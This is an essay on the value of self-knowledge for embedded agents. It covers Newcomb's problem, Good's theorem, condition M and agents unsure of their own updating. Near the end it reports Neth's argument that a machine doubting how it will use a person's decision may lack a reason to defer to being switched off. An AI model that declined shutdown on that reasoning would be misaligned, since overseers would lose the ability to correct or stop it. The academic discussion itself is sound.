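# The value of information about oneself for embedded agents

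## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

An embedded agent is an agent that is part of the environment it models and acts on. People, robots and running computer programs are all embedded agents. The brain or processor that makes a choice obeys the same physics as the things the choice is about, and can break in the same ways. Facts about the agent are therefore facts about its environment, and the agent can discover them, get them wrong or decide not to look into them.

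Work on when an agent with goals should want to learn about itself is spread across several fields. Decision theorists have worked out when information in general is worth having, and logicians have studied what a formal system can prove about itself. Some researchers in universal artificial intelligence, the mathematics of idealized agents that can learn any computable environment, now model agents that have to predict their own behaviour.

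### Alexei and Emmy

Most formal models of rational choice put the agent outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what these models omit by comparing two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he knows how each would respond to any sequence of presses. He can be unsure only about which game this is. He may press a button just to see what happens, so that he can rule out some of the games. This teaches him nothing about his own brain, but he doesn't need to learn about it because it is not in the game.

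Emmy is part of the world she acts in. She does not act on it from outside, as a player does with a game controller, and her action is one more fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She cannot even store a full model of herself, because it would have to be as big as she is. *Embedded World-Models*, an instalment of the web version published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." Emmy is also made of ordinary parts, which she can inspect, repair and rewrite, and which can fail or work against each other. Some of what she observes will therefore be about herself, the agent making the choice.

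Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because such agents stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it. Their main formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which plans optimally under a prior over all computable environments. Like Alexei, AIXI explores to narrow down which environment it faces. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

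In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) accept that dualism, which treats the agent as separate from its environment, does no harm in a program that plays chess or Go. It starts to mislead when other agents run the same source code, or when an agent has to check its own integrity and repair itself, as a space probe far from Earth or a robot in lethal surroundings might. In their "physicalistic" alternative, the environment has a hidden state containing facts about the agent that the agent cannot access, and the agent's model of the environment includes beliefs about its own future actions. An action can then both affect the environment and provide evidence about its hidden state. For example, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, but it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

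Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go a step further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and everything around it, and they update these beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they perceive. An agent's uncertainty about itself is therefore part of its uncertainty about the world. The motive is social, because an agent that leaves itself out of its model can hardly model others well when they are trying to predict it.

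### Five kinds of information about oneself

"Information about oneself" covers several different things, and results about one of them often fail to carry over to the rest. It may concern:

- the agent's code, as when a program reads its own source and finds that it matches the source of its opponent;
- its hardware and reliability, as when a space probe runs a self-test to find out whether radiation has corrupted its memory;
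- its beliefs and its way of updating them, as when a forecaster discovers that events she rates at 30% happen 80% of the time;
- its values, as when someone choosing between two careers is unsure how much money matters to her;
- its future actions, as when a man thinking of buying a year's gym membership tries to predict whether he will go.

The second kind is useful in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists spying, manipulation and damage among the things an environment can do to an agent inside it, and a damaged agent is worse at achieving its goals.

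The kinds also overlap. A deterministic program's code and inputs determine what it will do, provided the hardware runs it correctly. An agent that knew all this about itself might still not know its next action, because it might not have deduced that action from what it knows.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer whose algorithm we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and only an observation can remove it. We might also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and we have not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things we already know, and thinking alone can reduce it.

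Ordinary probability theory does not allow this second state of mind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", as it implies every other truth of arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeys the rule has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, by the same rule, a perfect Bayesian that knows its own source code should already know its own action. Assuming perfect logical knowledge is therefore a problem for Emmy, whose own choice is among the things she reasons about, but not for Alexei.

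A limited agent can get information about itself by making a decision. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, the opponent has the same source code as the agent. The agent knows that the code will produce the same policy in both of them, but it doesn't know what that policy is and can only find out by deciding.

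### Expected utility, EDT and CDT

Measuring the value of such information requires a standard for comparing choices, usually expected utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers over the act's possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability.

The probabilities of outcomes have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. She forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. If the student studies, she passes with probability 0.9 (utility 1) and fails with probability 0.1 (utility −8), for an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If she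 has fun instead, she passes with probability 0.2 (utility 5) and fails with probability 0.8 (utility −2), for 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so she should study.

The 0.9 here is a conditional probability, the probability of a state S given an act A:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

The formula is undefined when P(A) is zero, which is an obstacle for an agent that already knows which act it will take, as in the five-and-ten problem.

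An agent can also evaluate a policy instead of a single act. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation or history, such as "take an umbrella if the forecast says rain, otherwise leave it." Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, allows the rule to be random. Choosing the best policy beforehand often leads to the same actions as choosing the best act after each observation, but the actions can differ when something in the environment responds to the policy.

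An act can be evidence for a state it does not influence, so conditioning on the act can change that state's probability. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ on whether this evidence should guide choice. Under EDT, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Under CDT, the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues reduce the difference to one term. Let s be a hidden state that the act a does not affect. Both theories average over the possible values of s, but EDT weights them by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, and CDT weights them by P(s). When s includes facts about the agent, the theories disagree about whether the agent, while still deciding, should treat the act it is considering as evidence about itself.

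### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. Nozick specified only "enormous confidence" in the predictor; Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, assume it is right 90% of the time.

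| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats taking one box as strong evidence that the million is there. If utility is proportional to money, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so the agent takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already settled, so it gives the million the same probability q whichever act it is considering. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent takes both boxes.

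With these payoffs, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, far below 90%. Everitt and colleagues therefore think problems with the same structure are fairly common. For example, employers guess how trustworthy their employees are, and do better than chance. When the agent is an AI system, the predictor may even have the system's source code.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers argue that people who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who take two mostly leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers had better boxes in front of them and still passed up $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument about information. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so you can predict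 her advice and, the argument goes, should follow it. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a choice should always agree with what a fully informed friend would recommend, but one-boxers reject that principle in cases where the choice is itself evidence.

Other cases favour CDT more clearly. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. An agent holding a kitten would enjoy petting it, but petting is evidence of infection, so under EDT the agent refrains. Refraining spares the agent bad news about its body but doesn't affect whether it has the parasite.

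Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* ranked acts by conditional expected utility, came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision problem. In *Decision*, he objects that the story supplies too much information about the agent. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate in two senses: it correctly predicts nine in ten choices of either kind, and nine in ten of the agents it expects to take one box do so. Together, these fix the agent's probability for its own act at exactly one half before it deliberates, whereas in ordinary decisions that probability changes as the agent makes up its mind. The objection needs both senses of "90% accurate", but the usual calculation uses only the first, which does not fix the agent's probability for its own act.

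Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem in more than fifty years, but the two sides can partly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, while insisting that one-boxing itself is irrational when the time comes to choose.

### What goes wrong when the information is about oneself

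The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it. As Levine observes, an expected-utility maximizer values information only instrumentally. Alexei can ignore any information that turns out to be useless. Good's theorem makes this precise by showing that, under stated assumptions, free information never has negative value. Emmy, however, faces two difficulties.

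Information about oneself may be tied to the choice it is supposed to guide. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays a large fee. The contents record a prediction of the agent's own act, so the predictor is offering free information about oneself. An agent following EDT foresees that once it has seen inside the box, its choice will no longer be evidence about the contents, and it will take both boxes whatever it sees. If the predictor is 90% accurate, two-boxers usually find the opaque box empty, so the agent expects only $101,000 if it is shown the contents. If it instead pays a fee of $100,000 to stay ignorant and takes one box, it expects $900,000 − $100,000 = $800,000, so it pays. An agent following CDT would take both boxes either way, so it would not pay anything to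 avoid looking.

The other difficulty is that a model containing its own modeller may be inconsistent. MIRI gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. More surveying doesn't help, because the builders will deviate from any definite map. An agent that predicts its own next action and reads the prediction before acting risks the same problem, since it may then act differently. Randomizing sometimes resolves the contradiction. In rock-paper-scissors, it arises when two players are each trying to win and can each predict the other better than chance, and it disappears if both play every move with probability one third. However, this solution assumes that the players behave this way and have correct beliefs about it from the start. It doesn't explain how an agent could learn such beliefs.

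## When free information is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility can always expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing as by choosing immediately. The observation can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. A weather forecast, for example, may be wrong on the day it matters, but someone who knows how reliable forecasts are loses nothing, on average, by hearing one first.

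Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Ayer's example of a bettor who can work out a horse's chance of winning either from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that and many other facts about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, and he asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good replied that decisions based on the fuller evidence have at least as high an expected utility. He extended this reply to evidence the agent already has by treating that evidence as a record, and a look at the record as one more observation. An agent should therefore consult its own memory whenever doing so is free.

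Frank Ramsey had proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a two-page note first published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

### A robot tests its own arm

Information about oneself can behave like any other information. Suppose a robot has to move a crate and is 60% sure that its arm is sound. Lifting the crate is worth 10 if the arm is sound and −10 if it is not. Calling for help is worth 3 either way. Lifting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the robot calls for help and expects 3.

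Now suppose the robot has a free self-test that is always right. It will lift if the arm passes and call for help if the arm fails, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. Without the test, its expected utility is 3, so the test is worth 7.2 − 3 = 4.2.

A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose the result is right 80% of the time, whether the arm is sound or faulty. The probability that the arm is sound and passes is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that it is faulty but passes is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The table shows how much each act would add to the robot's expected utility under each result.

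| | Pass (probability 0.56) | Fail (probability 0.44) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4.00 | 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Call for help | 0.56 × 3 = 1.68 | 0.44 × 3 = 1.32 | 3.00 |

Without the test, the robot has to choose a whole row, and the better row totals 3. With the test, it can choose the larger entry in each column, for a total of 4.00 + 1.32 = 5.32. The 80% test is therefore worth 2.32.

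If the test's accuracy drops to about 55%, its value falls to zero. Lifting beats calling for help only when the robot is more than 65% sure that its arm works, and passing such a poor test doesn't make it that sure. The robot then calls for help whatever the result, so the test neither helps nor harms it. The calculation would be the same if the robot were inspecting a crane instead of its own arm.

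### The proof

Good's proof is the same comparison of rows and columns for any number of acts, states and results. Let P(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and u(a, s) the utility of act a in that state. If the agent chooses at once, it takes the act with the highest expected utility:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

If it observes first and gets result e, it replaces P(s) with the conditional probability P(s | e). This is called conditionalizing. It then takes the act that is best by the new probabilities. Before observing, it does not know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

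Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(e) × P(s | e) = P(s and e). In a table like the robot's, the entry in row a and column e is f(a, e) = Σₛ P(s and e) u(a, s). The value of observing first is then the sum of the column maxima, Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e). Exactly one result will occur, so each row's total is that act's ordinary expected utility, and the value of choosing at once is the largest row total, maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e).

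It remains to compare the two. Let a* be the act with the largest row total. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for a*, because a* is one of the candidates. Adding up the columns gives

Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ Σₑ f(a*, e) = maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e)

The sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums, which is Good's theorem. The two are equal only when the same act is best for every result, as with the robot's 55% test.

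Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximize total income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax scheme for each US state as by choosing one for the whole country, because it can always give every state the same scheme.

### What the agent has to assume about itself

The algebra is correct, but it applies only to certain kinds of agents and observations. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out what Good took for granted, most of which concerns the agent.

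| Assumption | About the agent itself? | Skyrms's example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks acts by expected utility, using probabilities for states that do not depend on the act | No, about the decision theory | An EDT agent refuses a free look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem |
| Observing changes neither the state nor the acts available | Yes, whenever the state includes the agent | A man lights a match to check that it is dry |
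| The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on the result | Yes | A prisoner expects a parasite in his brain to make him update on the opposite of what he observes |
| The agent is certain that it will then choose the best act | Yes | A compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst act |

The match example comes from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and Abbott keeps asking whether it is still dry. When the moment comes, Costello is sure that it is, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test gave him true information that would have been useful if getting it hadn't used up the match.

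Self-tests can go wrong in the same way, because the agent is testing something it needs afterwards. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure of its arm, so lifting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A harmless and perfect test would raise this to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. But suppose the test strains the arm, and one sound arm in five breaks just after passing. Lifting after a pass is then worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and testing first is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7. The robot should skip the test, even though the test is free and its result is always correct.

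An observation can also change what an act is worth without changing the outside world. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, and can read a plot summary before choosing. The summary would spoil the novel by revealing who did it, so the reader is better off choosing without it. An embedded agent's own knowledge is a fact about the world, and every observation changes that fact. Good's theorem assumes that this change affects the payoffs only by helping the agent choose.

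The assumption about decision theory excludes EDT, but Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for CDT if the result of the observation tells the agent only which state it is in, and does not change the utility of an outcome or its chance given the act and the state. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes that this is enough, citing cases where a predictor has set the payoffs based on whether the agent would look.

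The two assumptions about certainty require the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize and choose well, so actually doing both is not enough. Neth stresses in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent may update perfectly every time and still give some probability to failing next time, and Good's proof does not cover that agent. A machine that knows its processor can break has an obvious reason for such doubt.

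### Condition M

Good's agent learns one result from a list it could have written out beforehand, but a lot of learning doesn't work this way. The robot might hear a faint grinding in its elbow and become less confident in the arm, without being able to say exactly what it heard. Or it might hear nothing new and just think harder about what it already knows. Skyrms asks how much of the theorem still holds if we describe only the beliefs the agent might end up with, and not what it observes.

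He needs one condition, which he calls M. Let P be the agent's present probabilities, and let P* be one set of probabilities that it might have later. Then for every proposition q,

P(q | my later probabilities will be P*) = P*(q)

If an agent that satisfies M were told that it will later be 90% sure of something, it would become 90% sure of it immediately. It treats its later opinion as better informed than its present one.

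Suppose a diagnostic routine that the robot does not understand will leave it either 90% or 30% sure that its arm is sound, with equal probability. M implies that an agent's present probability is the expected value of its later probability, so if the robot satisfies M, its present probability must be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The other ingredient is that the expected utility of the robot's best act is a convex function of its probabilities. Let φ(p) be that expected utility when the robot gives probability p to the arm being sound. Calling for help is worth 3 for every p, and lifting is worth 20p − 10. The robot picks the better act, so the graph of φ is flat at 3 until p = 0.65 and then climbs to 10 at p = 1. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Here φ(0.3) = 3 and φ(0.9)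 = 8. The line joining these points has height 5.5 at its midpoint, p = 0.6, while φ(0.6) is only 3. The routine is worth the difference, 2.5.

The general derivation works the same way. By M, the agent's present belief is the average of its possible later beliefs. Because φ is convex, Jensen's inequality then implies that the average of φ over those later beliefs is at least φ of the present belief, which is the value of choosing at once. Showing that this average of φ is the value of waiting also requires M. The agent will judge its later act by its later probabilities, and M guarantees that it already accepts that judgement.

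Without this last step the conclusion can fail, even if the robot's expected later belief equals its current one. Suppose the robot thinks the arm is sound in 30% of the cases where the routine leaves the robot 90% sure, and in 90% of the cases where it leaves the robot 30% sure. Its expected later belief is still 0.6. But it would lift when it was 90% sure, where it now thinks lifting is worth 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4, and call for help otherwise. Running the routine would be worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, compared with 3 for choosing at once.

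Ramsey had argued from the same curve, and φ is his symbol. He considered a fact K that matters only because learning it would move the probability of some other proposition from p to r or to s. The expected gain is the gap at p between the curve and the straight line joining its points at r and s. He noted that this gain must be positive unless K is irrelevant, in which case p, r and s are all equal. His curve bends everywhere because he assumed that the agent can adjust its actions continuously. The robot has only two acts, so parts of its curve are straight, and some relevant information is worth nothing to it.

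An agent that is certain to conditionalize on one of a list of exclusive results satisfies M, so Good's original theorem is a special case. Skyrms also argues for satisfying M in general, because anyone who violates it is open to a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose the robot thinks that even if it later becomes 90% sure its arm is sound, there is only a 50% chance that it is. A bettor can buy a ticket from the robot today for 50 cents that pays $1 if the arm is sound, with the sale cancelled unless the robot becomes 90% sure. If it does, the bettor sells the ticket back for 90 cents and is 40 cents ahead whether or not the arm is sound. A small side bet that the robot won't become 90% sure gives the bettor a profit if it doesn't.

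Still, an agent may have good reason to violate M. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expects the song of the sirens to convince him that the rocks are harmless. He does not now regard that future conviction as evidence about the rocks, so he has himself tied to the mast. M is therefore best read as a test of whether an agent regards a coming change in its beliefs as learning. When the agent does, free information is worth having, including the results of pure thought.

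### Making an act depend on the answer

Skyrms's argument about betting assumes that tomorrow the agent will know what its probabilities are. Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which an agent looks and updates correctly but does not know what it has learned.

The agent is about to glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. It can see the hand's position only to within one, so if the hand is at 53, it learns only that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers it two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, the agent gives each bet a one-half probability of winning and buys neither. If it looks while the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so it becomes 67% confident in "even" and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position, so looking is certain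 to cost it 60 cents.

The agent could avoid the problem if it knew exactly what it had learned, since only a hand at 53 would leave it with 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. But then it could work out the hand's exact position, which its eyesight isn't good enough to tell it. Some philosophers reply that an agent can always tell what its evidence is, so the case must be misdescribed. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is far from obvious, and that advice as plain as "look before you leap" should not depend on it. The problem also arises only if the agent's confidence is spread fairly evenly over the three positions. If a glance left it 80% sure of the true one, looking would be a good idea. A program that can store a sensor's reading and inspect it exactly would also avoid the problem, so the case matters more for agents with eyesight like ours.

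Their other counterexample drops the assumption that agents maximize expected utility. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Gamble A pays $5 million on 2 to 11, and gamble B pays $1 million on 1 to 11. Gambles C and D are the same as A and B respectively, but also pay $1 million on 12 to 100, so D pays $1 million whatever the number. Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences, but several rival theories allow it.

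Suppose such a person can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two gambles on offer pay the same. If it is not, A and C are the same gamble, and so are B and D, so the person can no longer prefer A in one choice and D in the other. In at least one of the two choices, they would become willing to take the gamble they now reject, so by their present standards the information can only make that choice worse.

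Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, Conditionality, that holds in both cases: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent needs only a mechanism that carries out a rule such as "lift if the arm is sound, otherwise call for help," even if it never learns the answer.

For the robot, the question "is the arm sound?" turns two acts into four rules:

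- lift either way, worth 2;
- call for help either way, worth 3;
- lift if the arm is sound and call for help if not, worth 7.2;
- call for help if the arm is sound and lift if not, worth −2.2.

The list still includes the two original acts, as the rules that ignore the answer, so the best rule on it is at least as good as the better of those acts. This proof uses no probabilities or updating. It requires only that the agent's preferences put the options in a consistent order, which most rivals to expected utility theory also require.

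This is why the counterexamples to Good's theorem do not refute Conditionality. In the clock case, "buy neither bet, whatever the answer" is one of the available rules, and it is better than looking and then betting. In the lottery, someone who prefers D can choose "D whether or not the number is above 11." An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem would pay not to see inside the opaque box. But it could accept a device that made its choice depend on the contents, because it could set the device to take one box in either case.

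Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if two more conditions hold. First, looking must give the complete answer to a question the agent could have specified in advance, which fails in the clock example. Second, choosing after learning the answer must lead to the same result as choosing the best rule beforehand. This fails in the lottery example, and for any agent that would misread the answer or act badly on it.

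The robot could get its 7.2 without learning anything if an engineer fitted a switch that disconnected the lifting motor and sent the call for help whenever the arm was faulty. Without such a switch, the robot has to rely on its own later judgement to carry out the rule, and it needs a reason to trust that judgement.

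## Agents unsure how they will reason or what they value

An agent might distrust its later judgement because it expects to misread the evidence, or because it expects to read it correctly and then act badly. Skyrms gives an example of each, and both can be applied to the robot that has a perfect self-test and a 60% chance of having a sound arm.

A robot with the brain parasite that Skyrms's prisoner expects would update on the opposite of each test result. If its arm passed, it would believe the arm was broken and call for help. If the arm failed, it would believe the arm was sound and try to lift with it. These actions are sensible given its false beliefs, but they make testing worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.2, compared with 3 for choosing at once. A robot like the compulsive loser would interpret the results correctly but still call for help with a sound arm and lift with a broken one,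 so testing would also be worth −2.2 to it.

Ulysses is a different case, because the sirens' song is not a proposition he could have listed in advance and conditionalized on. His distrust shows up only as a violation of condition M. In Skyrms's version, he tries to keep the song from reaching him and, in case that fails, makes sure he can't act on its effect on him.

### A small doubt about updating

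The prisoner and Ulysses are sure that something will corrupt their judgement. Neth shows that a much weaker doubt is enough to make free information unwelcome. He calls an agent modest if it assigns any positive probability to failing to conditionalize, and he thinks rational agents should be modest. Whether someone will conditionalize tomorrow is an empirical matter, like whether they will have a stroke tonight. An agent that assigns failure zero probability can never raise that probability by conditionalizing, even if it learns that it has just taken a drug that impairs its reasoning.

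An agent can have good arguments for conditionalizing and still be unsure whether it will. Similarly, a runner can have good reason to finish a race, and plan to, while thinking there is some chance of dropping out.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A correct bet on heads or tails wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she would rather not bet. She can see the first toss before deciding. If she conditionalizes on it, she still won't bet. But she gives probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would leave her 90% sure of tails on the second toss, and seeing tails would leave her 90% sure of heads. She would then bet, and by her current probabilities that bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −$0.50. The expected value of looking is therefore −$0.50ε, which is negative for any ε above zero.

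The first toss was useless to Ann, so she gave up nothing by ignoring it. In a second version, the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads should make her two-thirds sure that the next toss will land heads. She can make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she makes the modest bet and expects 2/3 − 1/3 = $0.33. If she gives the first toss too much weight, she makes the reckless bet, which she values beforehand at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −$2. (In Neth's version she becomes 90% sure, which makes the bets tie, but above 90% the reckless one looks better.) If ε is the probability that she gives the toss too much weight, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should look unless ε is more than 1/7.

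To cover such agents, Neth redefines the value of information as

E(the act I will in fact choose after learning) − E(the best act now)

where both expectations use the agent's present probabilities. If the agent is certain to conditionalize, this is the same as Good's value. Otherwise it can be negative.

Neth proves that for every modest agent there is some decision in which free information has negative value. Suppose the agent should become 60% sure of A on learning E, but might become 80% sure instead. It is offered a bet on A that breaks even at 70% and is cancelled if E is false. The agent would correctly reject the bet at 60% but accept it at 80%, and it can already see that accepting would be a mistake.

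But someone has to design that bet around the error, and most decisions can tolerate more error. Suppose the robot gives probability ε to reading its perfect test backwards. The test is then worth (1 − ε) × 7.2 + ε × (−2.2) − 3 = 4.2 − 9.4ε, so the robot should run it unless ε is above about 45%. Free information is not always worth having for a modest agent, but much of it still is.

Neth also proves that doubt about updating never raises the value of information. Both proofs assume that, given the evidence, how the agent departs from conditionalizing is unrelated to which act is actually best. Neth calls this Evidential Independence. It rules out cases such as a clairvoyant who sees the first toss and foresees the second, and so does very well without conditionalizing on the first.

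Neth thinks modesty explains some sensible habits. For example, a teacher may prefer to grade papers without seeing the names. If George got an A on his first paper, that is some evidence about his second, but the teacher might give it too much weight.

In his dissertation, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) accepts that an agent unsure how it will update can make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. In his betting argument for condition M, Skyrms treats a guaranteed loss as a sign of irrationality, but Neth denies that it always is one. Neth also applies this uncertainty to a proposal for AI systems that let people switch them off. On that proposal, the machine defers because a person's decision is free information that it can use. A machine that doubts how it will use the information may not have that reason to defer.

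### Updating correctly and still being misled

Ann would be safe if she were certain that she would conditionalize. The agent in Ahmed and Salow's clock example has that certainty, but looking still costs it 60 cents. The table shows three of the 60 positions, with bets that cost 60 cents and pay $1.

| Hand at | Positions left open by a glance | Confidence in "even" | Bet bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
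| 52 | 51, 52, 53 | 33% | Odd | Loses 60¢ |
| 53 | 52, 53, 54 | 67% | Even | Loses 60¢ |
| 54 | 53, 54, 55 | 33% | Odd | Loses 60¢ |

The pattern continues around the dial. After looking, the agent thinks its favoured bet is worth about 67 − 60 = 7 cents, so it buys the bet and always loses.

The agent knows beforehand what it would learn at each position of the hand, but it can't tell exactly where the hand is. When the hand is at 53, the agent learns only "52, 53 or 54". It therefore can't rule out 52, where it would have learned "51, 52 or 53" instead. The same is true of 54, so the agent can't tell which of three different things it has learned.

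Good's proof also fails here. It sums over the columns of a table, one for each possible result, and requires the columns to be exclusive, so that the agent learns exactly which one it is in. On the clock, the possible results overlap, since position 52 is compatible with three of them, so the sum over columns is not the expected utility of looking.

Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can still act on evidence that is hidden from it in this way, because a theory of rational choice judges what an agent chooses given its beliefs and does not require the agent to inspect them. They cite the dog of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, which comes to three paths, smells no quarry on two of them and runs down the third. The dog chose rationally given what it believed, even if it did not know that it had beliefs.

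A milder objection is that the agent must at least know what it prefers. In a version of the story designed to meet this objection, the agent sees the hand for slightly longer when it is at an odd position. The extra time is enough to read the position exactly, but too short for the agent to notice. A glance always leaves the agent favouring "odd", with a confidence of 100% or 67%, so it knows in advance which bet it will buy. It will win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half, so looking still has an expected cost of 10 cents.

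The agent can still buy the losing bet if its confidence is spread unevenly over the three positions. Suppose it gives each neighbour of the true position probability y. Its confidence in the wrong answer is then 2y, so it will buy the losing bet at any price below 2y dollars. The price must also be above 50 cents, or the agent would have bought the bet before looking. Such a price exists whenever y is more than 1/4. This condition holds for someone who, when made to guess, is right one time in three and never wrong by more than one position.

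The clock example also relies on a principle about the margin of error in perception that some philosophers reject. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) gives an example that doesn't rely on it. An agent is about to look at and smell a wall. It is 99% sure that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. It gives 0.5% to a white sandalwood wall under red light, and 0.5% to a red wall of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. It has ruled out red light and perfume together. In all three cases, the wall would look red and smell of sandalwood.

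Das takes evidence to include facts about the outside world. Someone who sees a red wall has the fact that it is red as evidence, and someone fooled by the lighting does not, although they can't tell the difference. If the wall is red sandalwood, as it seems, the agent's evidence makes the agent certain of that. If the wall is white, the agent learns that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood perfumed to smell like it, and the agent's confidence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%. Confidence rises by the same amount if the wall is ordinary wood, so in every case the agent becomes more confident that the wall is red sandalwood.

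Das calls such an inquiry biased, and proves that for any biased way of updating there is a decision that the agent should make before looking. One example here is a choice between $0.9925 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before looking, the agent values the gamble at $0.99, so it takes the certain money. After looking, it would always take the gamble, so it now expects to lose a quarter of a cent by looking first.

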